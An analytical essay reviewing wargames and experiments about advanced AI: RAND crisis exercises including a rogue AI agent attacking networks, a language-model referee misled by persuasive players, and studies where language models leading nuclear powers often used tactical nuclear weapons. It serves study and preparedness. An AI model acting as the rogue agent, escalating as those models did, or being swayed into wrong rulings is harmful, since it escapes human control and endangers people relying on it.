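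In the two runs where players discussed what to ask of the public, they disagreed. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying machines that the AI could use. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the damage worse.

Every group wanted to shut down systems, but at least some players in each argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI. They wanted a plan for continuing to develop defensive AI during a cyberattack, which needs working data centres. The players don't seem to have resolved this conflict. One player in the Washington game based on *AI 2027* had a similar worry about unplugging everything. Different organisers wrote the two games, so the shared concern is better evidence of a real planning problem than repeating either game would be. A government planning a shutdown should decide beforehand which computers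 to leave on.

### Players' requests and analysts' conclusions

During each run, notetakers recorded what players said they needed and what their discussion implied they needed. RAND analysts then turned the notes into a list of capabilities and playbooks. For example, when players asked how to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, the analysts inferred that the government needs to know which networked machines are in use, must be able to work with the companies responsible for them, and might need shutdown switches and manual backups. That inference seems sensible, but the players may not have asked for all of these things, and Smith and colleagues don't list each group's final advice to the president.

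The prompt also strongly influenced some findings. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited the players to discuss it, so they were almost certain to find it important. The scenario also had the government already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems. The players' responses to different attackers were incompatible, which is more informative because it shows what a government would lose by misidentifying the attacker.

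The 1995 exercises support both interpretations. Molander and colleagues ran six exercises using a scenario in which Iran and the United States come into conflict around the year 2000 over a threat to Saudi Arabia, and networks in America come under attack. They too concluded that the United States might not know who was attacking, or even that an attack was under way. The gap may still exist in a new form thirty years later, or any exercise that hides the attacker may lead to the conclusion that governments need better ways to identify attackers.

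The two series differ on shutdowns. The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure wouldn't work as a defence, and some doubted that it would be possible in a crisis. In 2025 all four groups wanted to shut systems down, despite having the same doubts about feasibility. The change probably reflects the different opponent. A human hacker who loses access can try again from elsewhere, but an AI agent needs computers to run on. Switching them off may therefore remove the attacker as well as protect the target. The different answers are some reassurance that players were responding to the situation rather than the format.

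Smith and colleagues make few policy recommendations of their own. They mainly propose more exercises, in which some groups could identify the attacker quickly or would have better-protected infrastructure, and others would criticise draft playbooks. Giving groups different capabilities would make this what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. It would also test the central finding, because if players who know who attacked them still can't agree on what to do, the government needs more than faster attribution.

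### A pandemic and mass unemployment

RAND ran its biological weapons scenario more times, and more players disagreed over whether AI itself was the problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

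The players argued over whether AI makes biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Restrictions would hinder attackers nobody had identified, but would also slow science and business. Players also had to judge when to escalate and what might deter other countries from building biological weapons.

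Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would help against natural viruses as well as artificial ones, so a government could value them without accepting RAND's scenario. The same is true of the defensive steps that the Robot Insurgency players favoured regardless of who the attacker was. Recommendations like these are the safest to take from a crisis exercise because they depend least on how likely the crisis is.

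*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In both of RAND's scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", advanced AI causes profound economic disruption. The players considered what they would need to get through a period when the economy, public acceptance of institutions and technical control over AI might all break down.

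In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could rapidly displace entire categories of workers, and the synthesis concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. Unemployment benefits mainly support people until they find another job, usually one that uses similar skills. If AI takes over a whole occupation, those jobs no longer exist, and many people may run out of benefits at the same time.

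Shenk, Girven and colleagues go further in their main conclusion, that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government currently has. An exercise can show that none of the players knew of a fast enough tool, but establishing that none exists would take a review of laws and budgets. In at least one partial counterexample, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits in March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic closing American businesses. That was an emergency measure for people who mostly expected to go back to work, and it doesn't show that the government could pay such benefits for years, but it suggests that speed isn't always the main obstacle.

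The players' warnings also aren't independent evidence that mass unemployment is coming, since the disruption was part of the scenarios. Their views on what would fail first are more useful, particularly if people with different jobs agree. If executives, charity workers and civil servants in separate games all named the same missing programme, a legislator would have good reason to look into it. The games also spanned 13 months, so comparing them could show whether players' priorities changed as real AI systems improved.

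### Officials in Berlin, The Hague and Paris would face a different problem

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each for Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, so these sessions are much better evidence about officials' thinking than most runs of Robot Insurgency.

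The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the players' government had funded and publicly supported. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer did not help it control the new model.

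Officials spent much of their time discussing whether they were facing a national crisis or just a bad period of ordinary cybercrime. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that their own policy had failed and damaging a company they regarded as a strategic asset. They had no independent way to measure the model's risks, so they relied on what the company chose to tell them. They debated whether to share information about the threat only with close allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

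The priorities that Shamir and colleagues draw from the discussions follow these problems closely:

- Governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis.
- They should review how exposed their infrastructure and own systems are, so that they know what to protect first.
- They need their own technical experts to evaluate AI models, and can use public funding and contracts to obtain more information from developers.
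- They should prepare specific advice for the organisations most at risk, which officials found more useful than either broad warnings or silence.
- They need international arrangements that can start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

The European players appear more concerned with companies and allies, and less with China, than the American players, but the differences between their scenarios could account for all of this. The Americans faced a Chinese AGI programme and an attack that might have come from China, while the Europeans faced criminals and a company that their own government had backed. RAND could test whether the officials themselves differ by running FlowGPT with officials in Washington and Two Moonshots with the Europeans.

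The more informative finding is that both sets of exercises exposed the same lack of technical expertise inside government, though the crises and players differed. Players in Two Moonshots couldn't verify a company's claim to have built AGI, the Robot Insurgency groups wanted to analyse rogue agents quickly, and the European officials couldn't check a developer's account of its own model. The agreement isn't fully independent, because RAND helped design all three and one of the European project's partners works on this problem. Still, officials can easily check whether their own government lacks this expertise by asking who there could test a new model this week and how long they would need.

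### What repetition can and cannot establish

Across the scenarios, players repeatedly lacked information, such as who had attacked or whether a company's claim was true. They were also unsure of their authority, for example over private companies whose machines they wanted to switch off. And they lacked preparations such as lists of vulnerable systems, backups and agreed channels to other governments.

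Repetition makes such findings more reliable, but four runs aren't many. If a need comes up in all four, the true rate among similar groups could still be as low as 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%. These figures account only for chance, not for a prompt that leads every group to the same answer.

Repeated runs also help to find ideas that most groups miss. In Robot Insurgency, every group's plan for dealing with the rogue AI required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications networks they would use to coordinate. If each group had a one in four chance of noticing this, a single run would miss it 75% of the time, four runs 32% and ten runs 6%. An idea that appears once in four runs can matter more than one that appears every time,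 and this objection is clearly sound regardless of how many players raised it.

None of this indicates how likely the crisis is. Robot Insurgency deliberately emphasises a loss of control over AI because its potential scale made it worth examining, but acknowledges that it was unclear how such a loss might happen. Girven describes the aim of the whole series as "not prediction but preparedness". Running the exercise more times would not help estimate the likelihood, because the expert announces a rogue AI at the start of the second turn in every run.

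Players may still leave with a different view of the danger. In the 1995 series, Molander and colleagues found that players did not agree on how serious the threat from network attacks was, but almost always became more pessimistic as the exercise went on. The organisers became more pessimistic too, and attributed the change to seeing more hard problems without solutions. They may be right, but critics argue that "day after" exercises make catastrophe seem inevitable.

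Girven also hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Testing that would require scoring decisions and running the same crisis at different speeds with different groups. Smith and colleagues did not score decisions in Robot Insurgency, and every group played at the same pace, with two turns a week apart.

The largest gap in the American exercises is that nobody plays China. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted China to help lock down the world's networks, but they also wanted military options to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Both requests are reasonable from an American point of view, and nobody in the room had reason to see them differently. A Chinese team might suspect that the story about rogue AI was a cover for an attack if it saw American forces move while the United States asked for cooperation on Chinese networks.

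RAND could find out whether players make that mistake by putting a second group in another room, preferably people who have studied or dealt with the Chinese government. That group would get the same news from Beijing's side, including attacks on Chinese cities that might have come from America. After the first turn, the facilitators would tell each group only what the other had visibly done. Runs would be harder to compare because the groups would no longer all follow the same story. But if players used the back channel that every group asked for, real people would decide whether to answer.

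## Controlled experiments with human and AI players

A wargame is an experiment when researchers put many groups in the same situation, randomly assign each group one version of a single condition, and count what the groups choose. RAND gives every group in a crisis exercise nearly the same facts, but it hasn't deliberately changed one fact for half of the groups.

Suppose 40 teams play the US government, and each receives a Chinese offer to pause AI training. The researchers pick 20 teams at random and tell them that inspectors can reliably detect cheating. They tell the other 20 that inspectors can't. In the first group 14 teams accept the offer, compared with 6 in the second. The information about inspectors probably affected the teams' decisions. If the same 20 teams would have accepted whatever they were told, a random split would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction,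 only about 2.6% of the time.

Repeated free play doesn't show whether a factor caused an outcome. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw that games went better when states coordinated, but those teams may also have been better informed, or luckier with the dice. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly over both groups. It also limits the designer's influence on the result. Rules that push players towards a race affect both groups, so they can't by themselves explain why one group raced more, although they can still hide a difference, for example by making everybody race.

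Researchers remove much of the game to keep groups comparable. They usually script the opponent, offer a fixed menu of moves and prevent one choice from affecting the next scene. A player can't find a loophole in a treaty if the menu offers only "accept" and "reject", so an experiment is a poor way to look for the surprises that Schelling valued. Researchers can let teams play each other instead, but the two sides' decisions then depend on each other, so each game counts as one observation and 40 teams provide only 20.

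### Knowing or not knowing a rival's AI

In early 2023 the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The lab randomly assigned each player to one of two rooms. Both groups got the same briefing, except that one learned how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence services. The other group knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

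CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance without telling the players. The crisis began as a standoff, and in the first round each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 that CSIS had graded from 1 to 6 for severity. In the second round, Purple's missiles killed four of Green's military advisers, and in the third, Purple struck Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases. After the first round, the players chose military responses, said which part of Purple's command network to attack, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

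The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, the severity and targets of those responses, or their estimates of nuclear risk. CSIS concluded that AI capabilities had "no observable effect on strategy". The one exception came in the third round, when the players who knew little about Purple's AI struck back significantly harder with conventional weapons, hoping that a decisive blow would end the fighting. The better-informed players preferred limited strikes.

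The conclusion about strategy is broader than the experiment supports. Both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about the rival's AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI itself changes how people handle a crisis. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI.

With so few players, a finding of no difference also rules out very little. The table below assumes that half of one group chooses an option. It gives the share of the other group that would have to choose it for an experiment to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

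| Players or teams in each group | Share needed in the other group |
|---|---|
| 15 | 93% |
| 24 | 86% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 400 | 60% |

CSIS had 14 or 15 players per group, and they talked to each other, so their choices weren't fully independent. In the first round, responses of moderate severity made up 36% of choices in the informed group and 60% in the other group. A difference that large would matter a good deal among real governments, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

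The one significant result also needs some caution, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If AI knowledge had no effect, six independent tests would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶). The result is still worth testing in a larger trial, because governments in an AGI race would know little about each other's best systems. If ignorance makes officials act more aggressively, sharing some information with a rival could be safer than keeping everything secret.

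### 214 experts and a misfiring weapon

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial, in which 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia played in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president about a standoff in 2026 between an American carrier group and a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The Americans had a new AI-enabled weapon, and the teams had to recommend rules for using it. The trial randomized whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained.

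By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a response to China, which wanted to escalate in half of the versions and preserve the status quo in the other half.

China's attitude affected the teams' choices. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect, which is surprising, since one would expect officials to restrict an inaccurate weapon more tightly. But if the 48 teams were split evenly, each level of accuracy had 24 teams, and the table shows that a trial of that size would often miss all but very large differences.

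Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time. Of the teams that first chose restraint, 65% became aggressive. The AI weapon's misfire may have made these cautious advisers belligerent, but every team experienced it. A comparison group without the misfire would be needed to find out how many would have become aggressive anyway.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three of OpenAI's language models simulate teams in the same crisis. The models are now far out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their recommendations.

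The human results are still useful for evaluating current models. Lamparth and colleagues published their materials and all data that didn't threaten the players' privacy, so anyone can run a model through the same crisis and compare its decisions with those of 48 teams of experts. Few other AI-played wargames have a comparable human benchmark.

### A race with two choices

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) modelled a race to develop AI as one repeated decision. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players secretly chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Races lasted nine rounds on average, but players did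 not know when theirs would end.

The leader at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round follow from these rules:

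| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a company earns more points from unsafe development whatever its rival does. At 60% or 90%, it earns more by matching its rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe. Two companies that trusted each other could each earn 59 points, but each needs a reason to trust the other.

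Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. A participant's general appetite for risk, which they measured separately, didn't predict unsafe choices either. They then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves. When a participant had just played safe and the race was level, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Participants who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

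They attribute this last pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules of their game suggest a simpler explanation. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a participant who is sure to lose risks nothing by developing unsafely, and earns 2 points a round instead of 0.6 against an unsafe rival. In reality, the second-placed company's unsafe AI could still harm the company and everyone else. Repeating the experiment with setbacks for losers too would show how much of the effect remains. The trailing sides in Intelligence Rising also took desperate measures, and they too had little to lose under the rules.

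### Nuclear crises between AI players

An experiment with 400 teams of officials in each group is impractical. According to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a typical wargame for the US government costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars, and the best players are usually busy. Language models are cheap and always available. In early tests such as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), researchers had models run fictional countries, and most of the models escalated.

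In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement.

Every game included nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. There were no human players, so Payne compared the models with theories of strategy and with history. The games therefore can't show whether officials playing under the same rules would have used fewer nuclear weapons.

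The rules had a large effect. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and won none of its four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. Each turn also carried a small chance that an accident would make a player's action more extreme than intended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

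League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results from AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. At first the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

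League and Dawson contrast this with Payne's games, for which they cite a 95% rate of tactical nuclear use. In Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The rates for individual models imply that 32 of the 42 sides used tactical weapons, so at least one side could have used them in 20 of the 21 games, which would also be 95%. In either case, the figure is not the chance that any one model used them.

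The two sets of games support competing explanations of why AI players escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to training data, which in their view contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that it comes from the aims designers give the players. They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no set aims at first, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

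The wording of a prompt can change a model's decision even when the crisis stays the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same history of nine rounds and chose the move for the tenth and last. Their country was the only one with nuclear weapons, and the prompts differed only in language. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It also cites evidence that models' decisions change when a crisis prompt is reworded or run again. If the decision to strike depends on the language of the prompt, one set of runs in English is weak evidence about the crisis. Variation between runs isn't a fault in itself, since different groups of people also decide differently.

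### A language model as Russia

An AI player could also take the role that organisers find hardest to fill, the foreign adversary. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes this single game, which had five turns and covered about a day. It began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

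When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO players split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. The model was useful as a practice opponent because it created the kind of dilemma a good human opponent tries to create.

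The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found the simulated Russia's behaviour coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, took offence or gambled that NATO would back down first. This was partly due to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Vladimir Putin makes decisions. Payne's models played under different rules and made nuclear threats in every game. The models also differed, but the contrast gives little reason to think that either wargame shows how a real government would behave.

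Nobody ran the same crisis with humans playing Russia, so Wolfe had to rely on experts' opinions of whether the model's play was plausible. A stronger test would have Russia specialists play the country in some sessions and a model play it in others, then ask judges to tell the transcripts apart. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told SIGNAL Media that how well models can replicate an adversary is a "much harder question" than how well they can replicate American players.

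### The right average and too little variety

The most direct recent comparison of people and models uses the race with two choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play this race. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 human records from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

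In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rates for the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but a model can match that average without playing like people. Pham and colleagues used a computer to sort all the records by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two, and the two players began safely in both.

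This lack of variety is a serious weakness in a tool for exploring futures. Someone who runs a game a thousand times hopes to see the move that only one group in fifty would make, but a model that keeps playing two patterns may never make it. More runs would only measure the model's tendencies more precisely. The problem may get worse as models improve. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites research in which more capable models behaved more predictably, and *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a wider problem in which simulated people match the human average but underrepresent minority opinions.

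A player can also make legal moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The best current models would probably do much better. Still, anyone who uses AI players in a long game should check that they can track its state before interpreting their strategy, especially if the game involves secret moves and stolen technology.

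### AI as the facilitator

Some organisers keep human players and have a model adjudicate. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, reports that a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. In Contrary Research's game, the AI game master also keeps the teams' scores. Players wait less, and the organisers don't need an expert facilitator.

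However, players may be able to talk such a facilitator into wrong rulings. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested models as referees in a horror role-playing game with detailed rules. When players described their actions persuasively, the models ruled incorrectly 8% to 10% of the time on average, depending on the setting. Some models were much easier to sway than others.

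In Contrary Research's game, five teams each submit one to three actions in each of six rounds, for a total of 30 to 90 actions. If a model ruled wrongly on 9% of them, the chance of at least one error in 30 would be 94%. The true rate could be much lower, because the test used wording meant to mislead the referee. But these teams compete by describing their plans in ordinary language, so they have an incentive to make weak plans sound strong. Human facilitators can also be persuaded to make wrong rulings, so a fair comparison would give them the same requests. Errors are also easier to spot in Call of Cthulhu, which has a rulebook, than in a game with no rules for whether a cyberattack on an AI company should succeed.

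### What cheap repetition can test

The best argument for AI players is that they let researchers find out how far a game's design determines its result. CSIS points out that a crisis game that opens with China mobilised and American forces out of position tends to end in a Chinese victory. Writing many openings used to be expensive, but with AI players a team can run all of them, keep every prompt, and let others repeat the work.

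League and Dawson's puzzle suits this approach. A researcher could run four versions of their game, varying whether Red has a set aim and whether players choose moves from a menu or describe them in their own words. Every run would help to test both differences. With 100 runs of each version, the researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a set aim if it raised the share of games ending in nuclear use from 50% to 64%. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the effect depends on how a particular company trained its model.

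The researcher should also reword each version several times. Suppose nuclear use rises from 10% of games to 60% when Red gets an aim, and ten wordings of that aim give rates between 50% and 70%. The aim clearly matters to these players. If the ten wordings instead gave rates from 5% to 65%, the researcher would have learned mainly that the model is sensitive to phrasing. Organisers could use such runs to find the rules with the largest effects, then test those rules in their few sessions with officials.

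As of December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented set of games about a race to AGI in which AI players run the governments and companies, make secret moves and negotiate over superintelligence. The game that Pham and colleagues used comes closest, but its players can't spy, sign treaties or nationalise companies. Contrary Research has published the rules of a game that includes both the governments and the companies, but it has published no results, and people play the teams.

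Anyone who builds an AI-played version of Intelligence Rising can check it against the human games. In about forty of those, no team delayed a dangerous system at the last moment. If models playing under the same rules often delayed, they would not be reproducing the clearest result from human play. If they never delayed, the designers could reward delay slightly more in each batch of games to see when the models' behaviour changed. A few human sessions with that level of reward would show whether people respond to the same incentive.

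## Comparing role-play and games with what really happened

To test whether real leaders would behave like the players in a game, researchers need to compare the game with decisions people really made. Comparing two versions of the game can't show this. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School disguised the details of real conflicts and had groups act them out. They then counted how often the players reached the same decisions as the real parties.

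### Acting out a real dispute

One case was a 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq over water. Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which left less water for Iraq downstream. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, changed the names and gave the roles to students. The talks could end with Iraq declaring war, Iraq bombing the dam, or Syria agreeing to release more water. Syria released the water in nine out of ten sessions, as it did in reality.

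The procedure was much the same for most of the conflicts. Players received only their own role and read it before they read about the dispute. They met the other side and negotiated, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Then they marked the decision on a list, and each session counted as one forecast. Other people read the material and, without role-playing, picked the decision they thought most likely from the same list. Some were students using their unaided judgement, and others were game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically.

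Green first reported results for six conflicts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). The 2005 study dropped one and added three. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested people who thought carefully about every role but didn't play any of them. The table shows the share of forecasts that matched the real decision, averaged over the conflicts. Chance is the share someone would get right by picking from the lists at random.

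| Method | 2002, six conflicts | 2005, eight conflicts | 2011, nine conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 31% | |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% | |
| Thinking through the roles, students | | | 33% |
| Thinking through the roles, naval postgraduates | | | 31% |
| Acting out the roles | 64% | 62% | 60% |

These three results are not independent, because five conflicts appear in both of the first two columns and the 60% in the last column comes from earlier role-play sessions. But the gap is large, and few people expected it. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students acting out the roles.

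Spending more time didn't make the game theorists more accurate. In the 2005 data, those who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast were right 30% of the time, compared with 34% for those who spent less. Those with more than five years' experience did no better than those with less.

### Thinking through a role and writing a scenario

The 2011 experiment is the most relevant to written scenarios. Its participants read descriptions of all the parties, considered which decision each would prefer, and judged how likely each party was to get its way. Someone writing a scenario about AGI does much the same for Washington, Beijing and the leading companies. The participants' judgments were barely more accurate than guessing, while groups of students who knew only their own side's role were right about twice as often. This is the best experimental support for Schelling's view that a lone analyst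 can't reproduce what happens between two parties.

One of the conflicts illustrates what the analyst misses. In 1961 the appliance maker Philco proposed that a supermarket chain sell its appliances, with a discount on customers' monthly payments that depended on how much they spent on groceries. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reports that only 3% of the people giving an opinion expected the chain to accept the plan in full. Among groups that acted out the meeting, 75% accepted it, as the real chain had. Armstrong also gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people working on this case or one other, and asked them to discuss it from the decision-makers' point of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had no role descriptions. The improvement therefore came from the negotiation and not from knowing more about the parties. (The partnership turned out badly, so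 the players predicted the decision without showing that it was wise.)

*Role Thinking* (2014), a blog post summarising the 2011 experiment, objects that the experiment compared individuals with groups. Several people thinking through the roles together might have done better. Discussion didn't help Armstrong's pairs, which partly answers this objection, but the pairs covered only two conflicts.

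Writers of published scenarios also have far more time and help than the participants did. The results cast doubt on predictions by a writer who only thinks through each side's next move, but much less on predictions by one who has already watched other people play.

Writers can also use a better method called "structured analogies", a formal way of comparing a new conflict with similar past ones. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who used this method were right 45% of the time, against 62% for role-players. It could help with a dispute between a government and an AI company, because governments have had disputes with powerful companies before. It would help less with predicting how a cabinet would respond to a superintelligence.

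### A board with no opponent in the room

The conflict that Green dropped after 2002 resembles RAND's crisis meetings, where all the players are on the same side. Armstrong had people play the board of Upjohn, a drug company, after medical scientists had unanimously recommended taking one of its drugs off the market. None of the 83 groups, from 12 countries, withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose that option.

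So a role and a few colleagues can change what people decide even without an opponent. This supports RAND's format for the narrow purpose of finding out what a committee would recommend. However, the game theorists did even better on this case, predicting the decision 84% of the time. When one side's interests largely settle the matter, as Upjohn's did, a writer may be able to work out the decision as well as players can.

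### How far the results reach

Eight conflicts is a small sample, but role-play beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck only once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. That calculation doesn't account for how the researchers chose the conflicts. Researchers tend to remember disputes with surprising endings, and these make experts' predictions seem worse. The results for each conflict in the 2005 study allow a rough check for this bias.

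| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Acting out the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Philco and the supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
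| Water from the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |

In the first three rows, unaided judges did worse than chance, so those outcomes were probably surprising. Without those rows, role-players' advantage is smaller but still substantial. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 43% for unaided judges and 38% for game theorists.

The lists of possible decisions are a more serious limitation. They were short, usually three to six options, and the role-players saw them before they began. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was also compiled after the dispute had ended, when it was easy to make sure it included the real decision. A designer preparing a game about 2029 can't do that. If the real decision were missing 30% of the time, a success rate of 62% would fall to 43%. The missing decisions would include the kind that Schelling hoped players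 would discover.

The parties were also familiar to the students, who know roughly what a union, a company board or a government close to war wants. This may explain why casting mattered so little. In the steel case, Green gave some groups a "natural leader" as chairman and people good with numbers as the financial experts. Five of those eight groups chose the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups with random casting. This is mildly reassuring about AI games in which policy researchers play officials, but it doesn't help with the role of a misaligned AI, because no player has met one.

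Armstrong's own evidence suggests that the method works less well with many parties. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University had held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president. In the 12 contests with opinion polls, the conventions and the polls each picked the nominee eight times. An AI wargame with 14 roles is more like those conventions than like a pay negotiation.

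Participants' knowledge of the real disputes seems to have been a minor problem. The researchers asked participants whether they recognised the dispute. One student recognised the steel case but didn't remember the decision, and Green excluded a game theorist who recognised the artists' sit-in. Recognition would be a much bigger problem if the test were repeated with language models, which may have been trained on accounts of all these conflicts.

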